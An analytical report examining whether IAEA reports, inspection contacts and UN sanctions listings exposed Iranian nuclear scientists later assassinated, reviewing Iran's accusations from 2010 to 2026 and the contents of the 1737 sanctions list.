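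These rules apply only during an armed conflict. Israel maintains that it had been in one with Iran for years before June 2025, and the IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) made the same claim about its next campaign. If there was no armed conflict when earlier attacks killed Iranian scientists, human rights law governed those attacks, and it almost never permits killing a person because of his research.

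Under Schmitt's test, a record of who does what in a weapons programme could help a state argue that a particular scientist was a lawful target, but under the ICRC's reading it would usually not affect a civilian's protection.

### Whether killing scientists delays a programme

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries did this against nine national nuclear programmes. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they conclude that such attacks may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and that they could make a government want the weapon more. Whitlark had counted 48 killings at an earlier stage of the project, and she remarked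 at a seminar at NDISC, a security studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, that whether 48 is a lot depends on whether the strategy works.

The effect of killing scientists is hard to measure because states that do it often use sabotage, sanctions or bombing as well. Egypt never got its missiles, but Oren thought it far from clear how much the Mossad's campaign contributed to that.

The Institute for Science and International Security made the best case that the killings of June 2025 will have a lasting effect. It argued that probably only a few people in a very secret programme know how all the parts of the weapon fit together. The eleven dead scientists listed by Israel's armed forces were 60 years old on average, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive, so successors would have fewer documents to learn from. The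 president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, admitted that filling the gap would take time but thought others could do it.

Al Majalla tested this argument against a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They had argued that weapons designers rely on practical judgement that nobody can fully write down, and that nuclear weapons could in effect be "uninvented" if one generation stopped passing it on to the next. Al Majalla concluded that Israel had set Iran back by years but had not stopped this knowledge from being passed on, because some scientists had survived and others were in training at universities across the country. PBS similarly heard, for its documentary on the strikes, that Israel had gone after the older scientists but that Iran had apparently been training younger people for a decade or more.

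If this is right, a list of names can do more harm to a programme that shares its knowledge less widely, because secrecy makes key people harder to replace as well as harder to find.

### Iran's 189 names

Iran has also publicised the names of Israeli scientists. On 24 September 2025 its intelligence minister, Esmaeil Khatib, announced on state television that Iran had identified 189 Israeli "nuclear and proliferation scientists and top officials". The broadcast included names and identity cards of people it alleged worked on Israel's nuclear programme, according to Iran International's *Iran says it obtained secret files on Israel's nuclear program* (2025). It also showed private photographs of Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, with his family, which Iran said it had obtained from Israeli intelligence.

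Nobody outside the two governments can easily check whether the 189 people do the work Iran attributed to them, and anyone wrongly named is still in danger. Khatib also told Israel's prime minister that his own employees had worked for Iran for money and still did. True or not, this claim gave Israel a reason to investigate its staff, so the people Iran named, already in danger from abroad, may also have come under suspicion at home.

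Khatib said the names came from paid informants and stolen documents. They are unlikely to have come from inspectors. Israel has never joined the NPT or declared a weapons programme to the IAEA, so the agency would have had no routine way of learning who works in one.

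## Iran's accusations against the IAEA and the agency's replies

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, so the agency has had far more opportunity to learn the names of Iranian scientists than Israeli ones. Since 2010, Iranian officials and media have accused the IAEA of exposing these scientists in several ways. The accusations are easy to confuse, but each would need different evidence to support it.

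| Accusation | How the names would have got out | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors were spies | An inspector reported to a foreign intelligence service | Evidence about a particular inspector |
| Scientists who cooperated ended up on sanctions lists | The IAEA passed their names to the UN | Signs that the UN took the names from IAEA records |
| IAEA reports named scientists | The IAEA published the reports or sent them to governments | The reports themselves |
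| The IAEA was careless with its files | Someone leaked or stole them | A trace of the leak or theft |
| The IAEA gave names to Israel | An official secretly passed them on | An Israeli file that demonstrably came from the IAEA |

Anyone can check whether a published report names a scientist. Outsiders could test the other accusations only if the IAEA, the UN or an intelligence service released the relevant records.

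### The first accusations

On 29 November 2010, attackers in Tehran killed Majid Shahriari, a university professor, and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi, another nuclear scientist. Three days later Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, told reporters that some experts who had cooperated with the agency later appeared on UN sanctions lists, and that their lives were now in danger. "Of course the agency is responsible also," he said, according to a report by the German news agency dpa carried in Trend's *Iran* (2010). The Security Council had listed Abbasi in 2007 as a senior defence ministry scientist. The report doesn't mention a listing for Shahriari, or any contact between either man and an inspector.

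Iran did not repeat this charge or mention the IAEA when it complained to the UN eight days later. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (2010), Iran's ambassador in New York blamed the attacks on "certain quarters" that wanted to deprive Iran of peaceful nuclear energy. He asked the Secretary-General and the Security Council to condemn the attacks.

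Soltanieh had blamed the IAEA for names that ended up on a UN list, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad went much further and accused it of supplying names directly to Israel. At a conference in Tehran in support of the Palestinians in October 2011, he said Iran had investigated and found that the IAEA had given scientists' names "to the Zionists", who had then managed to kill the scientists. Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists* quotes him at some length, but none of the quotes cover who passed on the names or when.

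### Whom the IAEA named in November 2011

Iran objected to the IAEA's report of 8 November 2011. Soltanieh wrote to Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, that the agency had made scientists "targets for assassination" by terrorist groups, Israel and American intelligence by releasing their names. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) quoted the letter for ABC News on 18 November. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists'*, Soltanieh also argued that the IAEA had violated its safeguards agreement with Iran, and he reserved the right to demand compensation. He alleged that the agency had leaked the report to the American, British and French governments before its release.

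The IAEA named two Iranians in the report and its annex, Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Abbasi had survived the attack and become a vice president of Iran and the head of its Atomic Energy Organization. The IAEA named him because he had exchanged letters with Amano and met him in Vienna. It also cited his public remarks on uranium enrichment but did not link him to weapons work.

The IAEA linked Fakhrizadeh to weapons work and attributed its information about him to member states. According to them, he kept the leading role when some of the AMAD Plan's work resumed under a new organisation, and in mid-2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran. The agency said its broader account of how the programme was managed also drew on information from Iran and on its own enquiries, so it may have had other evidence about him.

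The IAEA described other Iranians by their employers. It mentioned groups at Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir universities that had published papers on how neutrons travel through materials, a subject relevant to both reactors and bombs, and a "senior official" in the later weapons organisation who had asked Shahid Beheshti University for help with calculations. A specialist could have found the names on the neutron papers with a literature search. So the report, which named two scientists and linked only one of them to weapons work, probably also made some unnamed people easier to find.

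The IAEA report came too late to explain the earlier attacks. Kreider and Momtaz counted four Iranian scientists who had died since 2007 and a fifth who had barely survived, all before the report was issued. On 11 January 2012 attackers killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, whom the report does not name. Later attacks did kill Fakhrizadeh in 2020 and Abbasi in June 2025, but somebody had already located Abbasi a year before the report, and the report's information about Fakhrizadeh came from governments.

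### What Iran put in its formal complaints

Iran's mission in Vienna objected to the report in a 64-paragraph note dated 18 November 2011. The agency circulated it the next month as INFCIRC/833, the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 December 2011 received from the Permanent Mission* (2011). In the note, Iran cited the secrecy clauses of the Statute and of its safeguards agreement, and accused Amano of failing in his first duty, to protect confidential information. Its examples of disclosed information were the number of centrifuges installed and the amount of nuclear material in them. Iran did not complain in the note that the IAEA had named its scientists, or mention that any of them had been killed. The mission may have thought that Soltanieh's letter covered the matter.

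One objection in the note weakens the case he made in the letter. Iran maintained that paragraphs 23 and 24 of the annex came directly from American intelligence, and paragraph 24 is where the IAEA described Fakhrizadeh's later career. If Iran was right, the United States already had this information, so the IAEA could not have revealed it to the CIA. The IAEA could still have revealed it to other governments or to armed groups. Iran also called the information false, but that doesn't defeat the complaint, because a false claim that a man builds nuclear weapons can also endanger him.

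Iran also disputed the IAEA's account of what it had acknowledged in 2008. It wrote that it had honestly answered questions on matters such as the defence ministry's name and address, and that the IAEA had wrongly treated these answers as confirming forged documents. The IAEA had reported that Iran also acknowledged names of people, but Iran did not address this in the note.

In the note, Iran accused the IAEA of working with intelligence services, but its main accusation was that the agency repeated what American, Israeli and other Western services had told it. Iraq, by contrast, accused UNSCOM inspectors of collecting secrets for their governments. Iran itself named an IAEA inspector and the agency's nuclear weapons expert in the note, which it then asked the IAEA to post on the agency's public website.

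After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Soltanieh wrote to the chair of the Board of Governors in a letter dated 17 January 2012, which is in INFCIRC/835, the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012). He called the killing a violation of the IAEA's Statute and international law and asked member states to take concrete measures against attacks on scientists, but he did not accuse the agency of anything.

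INFCIRC/836, the IAEA's *Communication Dated 9 February 2012 Received from the Permanent Mission*, contains a letter he sent to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. In it he again asked for measures to prevent such killings, according to Trend's *Iran urges NAM act on nuclear scientist's murder* (2012). He made a similar appeal to reporters during an annual meeting of the IAEA's members, at an event where the widow of one of the scientists spoke. Dawn quoted him as saying, "We want all scientists of the whole world, to be protected."

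Iran continued to complain about confidentiality after Amano died and Rafael Grossi took over. On 4 December 2020, a week after Fakhrizadeh's assassination, its envoy Kazem Gharibabadi urged the IAEA to keep safeguards information confidential. According to *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020), a report by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, he was responding to a leak about Iran's plans to install more centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment site. In 2021 he wrote to Grossi about protecting confidential information, and the IAEA published the letter as INFCIRC/954.

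### The book "Fire at Knowledge"

Some time after Iran's nuclear deal of July 2015, Seyed Yasser Jebrayeeli, the deputy head of Iran's semi-official Fars News Agency, sent Amano *Fire at Knowledge*, a book that Fars had published about the killings. In his covering letter, which The Tower quoted, he claimed that the IAEA's "lax control" of its members' data had given Iran's enemies access to the scientists' names and personal information.

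The Tower, a pro-Israel news site, summarised this as an accusation that Amano had leaked information. In the passage it quoted, though, Jebrayeeli accused the IAEA of negligence, which doesn't imply that anyone at the agency deliberately helped Israel. Negligence is easier to believe than Ahmadinejad's version, because the Parastoo hackers took contact details from an old IAEA server in 2012. But those details belonged to experts who worked with the IAEA, and the theft came after the killings of 2010 to 2012.

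### The files Iran said it had seized

In early June 2025, Iran announced that it had obtained a large archive of secret Israeli documents. On 10 June, three days before Israel attacked Iran, Fars quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source about its contents. The source said the IAEA had been passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence through secret channels. According to *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, a report by Russia's state news agency TASS, Fars also alleged that the IAEA had disclosed the names of scientists who were later assassinated. These two claims need separate proof, since a letter about centrifuges could reach Israel without naming any scientist.

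Iran then published some of the files. The Israeli news site Ynetnews, in *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, described them as largely the academic correspondence of a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA. Some of the emails concerned a panel organised by the University of Washington in November 2020. The envoy was uncomfortable about appearing with an academic who would talk about Israel's nuclear programme while she herself ignored it.

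Fars claimed that the documents proved Grossi had followed Israel's orders, but Ynetnews found that those published so far didn't appear to deal with him directly. Ynetnews also didn't describe any list of Iranian scientists among them.

If the emails are genuine, Iran had obtained some Israeli correspondence and may have had much more. The emails do not show that the IAEA gave Israel anything. Even one of Iran's own confidential letters in an Israeli file would not show how it got there, since Israel could have hacked the IAEA, recruited someone in Tehran or received a copy from a friendly government. A covering note from an IAEA official would be much stronger evidence that the agency had supplied it.

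The private photographs of Grossi that Iran broadcast in September 2025 are even weaker evidence that he was taking orders from Israel. If they did come from Israeli intelligence, they suggest that Israel was watching him, which it would have had less reason to do if he was.

### How the IAEA has replied

The IAEA has said little in its replies. In 2011 it declined to comment to Kreider and Momtaz on whether it had put scientists at risk. Amano must have responded at some point, because Jebrayeeli wrote that he was "stunned" to hear Amano demand corroborative evidence of the agency's role in the killings. Fars sent Amano its own book as proof. Under Grossi, the agency did not immediately respond when Iran's nuclear chief accused him in November 2026 of relaying information to Iran's enemies.

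The IAEA has also published several of Iran's complaints at Iran's request. It circulated INFCIRC/833 and INFCIRC/835 "for information", with a short cover note and no rebuttal.

The IAEA's reticence is weak evidence for or against the accusation. To prove that it never gave Israel a name, the agency would have to account for everything its staff had ever told Israeli officials, and it still could not rule out a leak by a rogue employee. It can reasonably ask its accusers for evidence first.

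The agency could say more about the 2011 report, since anyone can read it. Amano had told the Board that he wanted all member states to be fully informed of the basis for the IAEA's concerns. That is a good reason to describe how the suspected weapons programme was managed, and perhaps to name the man who ran it, but it is less clear why governments, let alone the public, needed to know where he had moved his office.

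### The accusations of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in an offensive that began on 28 February 2026. On 8 September, Iran told the Board that past breaches of confidentiality at the IAEA had revealed sensitive information, and that this information was later used to help sabotage nuclear facilities under safeguards. Al-Alam (2026), Iran's Arabic-language state broadcaster, reported that Iran made the statement under an agenda item on nuclear security and also criticised the Board for staying silent about the attacks. As reported, the statement did not mention scientists.

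Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, made a harsher accusation in November. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had "in effect, become one of our enemies" and was passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *İran*, a Turkish account of the same interview, reports that Eslami also called this conduct an abuse of an international organisation's powers and said it exposed structural weaknesses in the NPT.

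Neither account specifies what information Grossi was accused of passing on, and neither mentions scientists. Eslami had been discussing an American threat to bomb a mountain in Iran, so he may well have meant information about sites.

On 15 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained that IAEA reports repeatedly reached Western media before their official release. He called the leaks intentional and blamed American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The leaks are the easiest part of Iran's case to accept, because the 2011 report was on a think tank's website within about a day, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone at the IAEA was responsible.

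### What Iran has used the accusation to justify

Iran had stopped discussing its suspected weapons work with the IAEA in any substantive way by August 2008, more than two years before Soltanieh first blamed the agency. The earliest killing listed in Iran's December 2010 letter to the United Nations took place in January 2010. A government that fears for its scientists has a good reason to keep inspectors from interviewing them, but the listed killings cannot explain why Iran had stopped substantive discussions by 2008.

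In INFCIRC/833, Iran defended its refusal of interviews on legal grounds, citing the work plan it had agreed with the IAEA in 2007 to settle the remaining questions about its programme. Iran argued that the plan required it only to assess the documents it was shown and did not provide for visits, meetings, personal interviews or sampling.

Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, publicly ruled out interviews with nuclear scientists in May 2015, while Iran was negotiating the nuclear deal. Attackers had already killed several of them, so fear for the others' safety was reasonable. But refusing interviews also hides whatever the scientists know about a weapons programme, and an outsider can't easily tell whether protection or secrecy matters more to the government.

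After the war of June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA and made the security of the country's nuclear facilities and scientists an explicit condition for resuming it. Israel had just bombed the facilities and killed many of the scientists, so a legislator had reason to vote for the law even without believing that the IAEA had passed on names.

According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran later allowed inspectors to make occasional visits to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor. But it kept them away from the bombed facilities and stopped providing updated reports on its nuclear material.

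Iran's main public reason for this in 2026 was military attack. In August Eslami said that inspectors could not enter damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had last done so 20 years earlier (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

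Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, told the Board that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Iran also called it "irrational" to expect normal safeguards during continuous aggression, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). Later that month, President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In late November, Tehran was demanding that the IAEA condemn the attacks before inspections could resume.

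A wartime protocol might make visits to bombed sites safer, but neither a condemnation nor a diplomatic agreement would in itself protect scientists' names. Iran asked the Board on 8 September to take breaches of confidentiality seriously, but in these statements it never made better protection of the IAEA's files a condition for letting inspectors back in. The accusation seems to have added to Iran's distrust of the agency, but not to have been its main reason for withholding access.

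Iran's leaders also criticized their own security services. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul* reported in late November 2026 that Mojtaba Khamenei, the current supreme leader, had ordered an overhaul of the intelligence system. The speaker of parliament said incidents in recent years had exposed major gaps in it.

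## UN sanctions lists that named Iranian scientists

Soltanieh's first complaint, in December 2010, was about scientists' names on a UN sanctions list. Whereas an inspectorate can use a name that only a few of its staff ever see, a sanctions list has to be public, because banks must freeze a listed person's money and border officials must look out for him. It also has to give enough detail for them to recognise him.

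UN Security Council Resolution 1737 started the Iranian list in December 2006. It required every state to freeze listed people's assets on its territory and to notify a new committee, made up of all 15 Council members, whenever a listed person entered or passed through.

### Who chose the names

Part of the first list came from a web search. *Seeking Iran Intelligence, U.S. Tries Google* (Linzer, 2006), a Washington Post article, reports that the State Department asked the CIA for the names of Iranians involved in secret weapons work. The CIA refused, citing its workload and the need to protect its sources. A junior diplomat then searched Google for terms such as "Iran and nuclear" and found more than 100 names. They included dozens of Iranian diplomats, as well as people who had spoken with UN inspectors or gone to Vienna for IAEA meetings. The CIA would not check so many people, so the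 State Department cut the list in half, and the CIA eventually approved a handful.

Linzer didn't report whether anyone who had met inspectors remained on the final list. But her account describes how such a person could become a candidate for sanctions without the IAEA passing on his name.

European officials told her that their governments had drawn up nearly identical lists without relying on Google. The Americans, British and French had agreed to avoid anyone whose listing they could justify only with secret intelligence, and to choose people whose jobs publicly tied them to the nuclear and missile programmes. An intelligence official explained that if they had used a name from a secret source, someone would have asked, "Why this guy?" The CIA believed that none of the 12 people they chose was directly connected to Iran's most suspicious nuclear work.

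The Council could add people later by attaching their names to a new resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom submitted the next one, resolution 1747, in March 2007. Members voted on each resolution as a whole, including the names.

The committee could also add names between resolutions. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* (2007) allowed a state to propose a person in writing with, as far as possible, identifying details and an account of his involvement. All 15 members had to agree, though the chair could treat five working days of silence as agreement. The committee met in private and kept a state's information confidential if the state asked, but it published the resulting list on its website.

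### How many were scientists

The UN Security Council's *List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* names 43 people. The table sorts them by the UN's description of their work and counts a general who ran a university as military.

| Where the name was added | People | Called scientists | Other technical staff | Managers and officials | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
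| Resolution 1737 (2006) | 12 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Resolution 1747 (2007) | 15 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Resolution 1803 (2008) | 13 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Resolution 1929 (2010) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Committee decision (2012) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 13 |

Only the entries for Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh use the word "scientist". Including people the UN described by their technical work, such as making centrifuge parts, brings the number to ten. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the managers must have trained as scientists or engineers. The one person added in 2010 ran a nuclear technology centre, and a summary of the resolution written at the time called him a scientist.

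The first resolution had mostly named people in senior posts, which were often public. In resolution 1803 (2008), the Council described several people only by the work they had done and gave no post. One entry consists of a name, a year of birth and a role in producing very pure magnesium. Such people were probably less well known than generals and directors, so the listing may have added more to their exposure.

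### What an entry contains

A full entry has fields for a person's name and aliases, post, date and place of birth, nationality, passport and identity card numbers, address and date of listing. The last field, "other information", often gives the reason for the listing. The UN filled in these fields unevenly, as the entries for the two scientists show.

| Field | Abbasi | Fakhrizadeh |
|---|---|---|
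| Post | Senior defence ministry scientist | Senior defence ministry scientist, former head of the Physics Research Centre |
| Birth | 1958 or 1959, in Abadan | Not given |
| Passport | Not given | Two numbers, probably Iranian |
| Address | Not given | Not given |
| Listed on | 24 March 2007 | 24 March 2007 |
| Other information | Links to the Institute of Applied Physics; works closely with Fakhrizadeh | The IAEA asked to interview him about the centre; Iran refused |

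A bank clerk would mainly need the birth and passport details, while a foreign intelligence service would be more interested in the posts people held and who worked with whom. The original annex, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007), already had everything about the two men's work but no birth or passport details. The listing therefore exposed their roles at first but gave banks little to identify them by.

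The list never identified people very well. Fifteen of the 43 entries still give no birth details, passport, identity card or address. The entries for the two Qods Force members added in 2012 give the same two passport numbers, in reverse order. A uranium-mining director has almost the same name as Qasem Soleimani, the Qods Force commander, and the director's entry has no date of birth or passport number to tell them apart. A bank could easily freeze the wrong man's account, and anyone who used the list to find a scientist would have had the same trouble identifying the right person.

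The list is also of little use for finding where someone lives or works. Only one entry, for a bank chairman, gives an address.

### An interview request becomes a reason for sanctions

Fakhrizadeh was not on the first list, although a web search could have turned up his name. emptywheel's *googling laptops of death* (2006), a post on an American political blog, pointed out that an earlier Post article had named him as the man supposedly at the centre of the suspected weapons work. That article also quoted an American source as saying, "We want him produced for U.N. inspectors." The blogger would have put him at the top of the sanctions list.

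The Council listed him three months later. The entry describes him as the former head of the Physics Research Centre, a military research body, whom the IAEA wanted to interview but Iran would not make available. It doesn't mention the suspicion that he was running a nuclear weapons project.

The three governments that drafted the resolution probably knew about the request from the IAEA's reports to the Board of Governors. If anyone asked why they had chosen this man, a question that had worried American intelligence, they could cite the IAEA without mentioning their own sources.

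Interview requests usually stay between the IAEA and the state, but this one appeared in a public document that every bank and border service was supposed to consult. The United States probably learned nothing from it, since its officials had already discussed him with a newspaper. A government or armed group that only vaguely suspected him would have learned more.

The entry also counts Iran's refusal of an interview against Fakhrizadeh, though it gives no sign that anyone asked him whether he wanted to talk. Other Iranian scientists could have concluded that if the IAEA asked to see one of them and Iran refused, he might end up on a sanctions list, and that if Iran agreed, his own government might wonder what he had told the inspectors. The safest course would then be to make sure that the inspectors never heard of him. The listing can't explain Iran's refusal, which came earlier, but it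 gave scientists and officials a new reason to refuse the next interview.

In September 2025, almost five years after Fakhrizadeh's death, his entry still contained the same sentence about Iran's refusal to make him available. If the drafters hoped to shame Iran into changing its mind, they failed.

### Removal and return

The UN replaced the old list with a shorter one under resolution 2231, which accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal. The United Nations (2016) reported that the new list left out 36 people and organisations. By October 2023, the list still included 23 of the original 43 people and 61 of the 78 organisations.

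Both scientists were among those who stayed on the list. Fakhrizadeh was therefore still under UN sanctions when he died in November 2020. According to *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh*, a profile on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, he remained under sanctions until they expired on 18 October 2023. The next day the UN Secretariat took the list off the Security Council's website, according to a UN note to members.

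By then many others had copied the names. The European Union had listed both men within a month of the Security Council doing so in 2007, and the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also sanctioned them. Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani* contains far more than his UN entry did, including his university posts and research subjects. A listing gives researchers and journalists a reason to compile such a profile, which stays online after the listing ends.

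The UN list came back into force in 2025. Resolution 2231's snapback procedure allowed a party to the deal to restore the earlier sanctions by complaining that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it on 28 August, according to the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). The UN Secretariat declared the old resolutions back in force from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. Its note, which Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency published in *UN Reimposes Sanctions on Iran Following Expiration of Resolution 2231 Process*, put all 43 people and 78 organisations back on the list.

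The Secretariat restored the list as it had stood in July 2015, so it included people who had since died. Among them were Abbasi, whom Israel had killed about three months before the restoration, and Soleimani, whom the United States had killed in January 2020. A listing can still freeze assets held in a dead person's name. For those still alive, the restored entries added little exposure, because they described jobs from a decade or more earlier in a document that had been public for years.

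Governments disagree about whether the restoration is valid. The United Kingdom reapplied all 121 listings, and the Government of Pakistan (2025) attached the names to its own order. Russia and China reject the restoration, and in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) said these two permanent members of the Council had done so "formally, repeatedly and unequivocally". A bank in London therefore has to apply the list, but a bank in Moscow or Beijing presumably doesn't. The names remain public even though the dispute limits what the sanctions can achieve.

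### Whether naming scientists was worth it

The best argument for listing a person is that some measures don't work without a name. A state can't freeze a scientist's foreign bank account if it doesn't know whose account it is, and a border official usually can't tell from a passport who the traveller works for. It is doubtful that this mattered much for a weapons scientist. Someone like Fakhrizadeh is unlikely to have kept much money abroad under his own name, and Iran had good reason not to let him travel.

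Council members also disagreed most about travel restrictions. Russia was building a reactor in Iran, and some of the people proposed for the list were connected with the project. A European diplomat told Linzer that the Russians thought it would be "demeaning" for such people to ask the Council for permission to visit Russia. In 2006 the Council settled for requiring notification of travel, and in 2008 it barred five people already on the list from travelling.

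The notifications were supposed to include the traveller's passport number, the dates and times of the visit, the route and the means of transport. If a listed person travelled, the listing could therefore create a second, less public record of his movements, which every government on the Council could see. An adversary would have learned much more about his whereabouts from this record than from the published entry.

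Supporters can also argue that the threat of being listed discourages scientists from joining a weapons programme, but the list itself gives some reason to doubt this. Its notes record that three of the people on it later served as deputy ministers and that Soleimani rose in rank. Abbasi went on to run Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Iran evidently didn't treat a UN listing as a disgrace. The threat may have worked better on younger scientists who hoped to work abroad, or on foreign companies that might have dealt with them, but this is hard to verify because there is little record of people who stay away from a programme.

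Because the list was published, a scientist named on it could at least see the accusation and contest it. He could petition the UN himself, through an office set up for the purpose, or ask his own government to take up his case. But the committee decided by consensus, so a single member could keep him on the list, and he had no right to see evidence that a state had supplied in confidence. He would also have had to explain that he was not, or was no longer, involved in the work. If he worked in a secret programme, that could mean disclosing what he really did, which Iran might treat as a crime.

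The United Nations' *Security Council Removes Bank Sepah and Bank Sepah International from 2231 List* records the removal of Bank Sepah, an Iranian bank, from the list. The snapback of UN sanctions later returned the bank to the list.

The main argument against naming scientists is that a list of 43 people, drawn from a programme that employed far more, shows everyone whom the Council considers important. How much a listing reveals depends on the person. The CIA had kept the names of people in the secret warhead project off the first list, so it would have been a poor guide for an adversary looking for weapons designers. The entries for Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh were more revealing, because they linked the two men to each other and to military research. Both men later died in attacks, but that alone doesn't establish that the listing helped the attackers.

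The Council also faced a conflict between fairness to the people it listed and their safety. Explaining more fully why it had listed someone made it easier for him to respond, but could also reveal more about his work to an adversary.

### Whether listing organisations would have been enough

The Council probably did not need to name most of the 43. Resolution 1737 froze the assets of listed organisations and of anyone "acting on their behalf or at their direction". Listing the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran therefore covered money that an engineer handled for it, even if he was not listed himself, but did not cover his own savings or restrict his travel.

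The Council largely shifted from listing people to listing organisations. The first three resolutions named 40 people and had 35 entries for organisations, while Resolution 1929 added 40 organisations and one person. The drafters may have run out of well-known people to list, but they still imposed much broader sanctions while naming almost no one new.

Fakhrizadeh is the hardest case. His organisation had reportedly closed and reopened under another name, so listing only his employer might have missed him after each reorganisation. But a public listing could also be most dangerous for someone like him.

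Even if the Council had good reason to name Fakhrizadeh, it didn't need to mention that inspectors had asked to interview him. That detail was no use to a bank, and anyone deciding whether to cooperate with inspectors could see what had followed from their request. His former post and the later passport numbers would have served the sanctions just as well. Abbasi's entry also didn't need to say that he worked closely with Fakhrizadeh. This helped explain why the Council had listed Abbasi, but it didn't help border officials recognise him.

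## Whether inspection records led to the killings

Fereydoun Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh went onto the UN list in 2007, and both later died in attacks. To show that the IAEA's records led to a killing, Iran would have to establish four things about the victim:

1. The IAEA held his name.
2. The name left the IAEA.
3. The attackers did not already have it.
4. The attackers used it.

If any of these steps is false, the claim fails. Someone who thinks each of the four is 70% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think the whole claim is about 24% likely.

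### What would count as evidence

An interview note or government letter naming a scientist would show that the IAEA held his name. Outsiders can't search the agency's files, but a scientist's job gives some indication of whether it had his name. Inspectors regularly visit declared sites and meet the people who run them, but they have little routine reason to meet a university physicist. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, told PBS that the scientists killed in June 2025 were university lecturers who had not worked for his organisation. Abbasi was an exception, since he had run the organisation, and Amir Hossein Feghhi appears to have been another, since the Institute for Science and International Security describes him as a deputy head of the organisation. If Eslami was right about the rest, ordinary safeguards would not have given the IAEA most of the scientists'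 names.

A published report is enough to show that a name left the IAEA, but a secret transfer is much harder to prove without a document or a witness. Days after Majid Shahriari was killed in 2010, Iran's intelligence minister said that some inspectors were spies, but AP reported that he did not elaborate or identify any of them.

If an intelligence file, a newspaper article or a sanctions notice named a scientist before the IAEA learned of him, the attackers could have learned his name without the IAEA. This seriously weakens Iran's claim, because governments, possibly including the attackers' own, supplied much of what the IAEA knew about the suspected weapons work.

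Only the attackers know what sources they used to identify the scientists. Nobody has officially admitted the attacks of 2010 to 2012, which many people attribute to Israel. BASIC's *Country Report* (2012), from a British think tank, notes that Israeli officials would neither confirm nor deny involvement in the January 2012 killing. Israel claimed the killings of June 2025, and the IDF (2025) credited its Intelligence Directorate. This is weak evidence that inspection records weren't used, because an army would be unlikely to reveal a source inside the IAEA in a press release.

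### The record from 2010 to 2026

The table omits the fourth step because there is no public evidence about it in any of these cases. "No sign" means that no public evidence has appeared, and "2011 report" means the IAEA's November 2011 report.

| Person and date of attack | On the UN list or in the 2011 report beforehand | Known contact with the IAEA | Did the IAEA hold the name? | Did the name leave the IAEA? | Did the attackers already have it? |
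|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, January 2010 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Unknown |
| Majid Shahriari, November 2010 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Unknown |
| Fereydoun Abbasi, November 2010 (wounded) | UN list | None | Yes, at least from the UN list | No sign | Yes, at least from the UN list |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad, July 2011 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Unknown |
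| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, January 2012 | Neither | Iranian media reported a meeting with inspectors | Probably | No sign | Unknown |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | Both | Iran refused an interview request | Yes | Yes, in the 2011 report | Almost certainly |
| Fereydoun Abbasi, June 2025 (killed) | Both | Met the Director General in 2011 | Yes | Yes, in the 2011 report | Yes |
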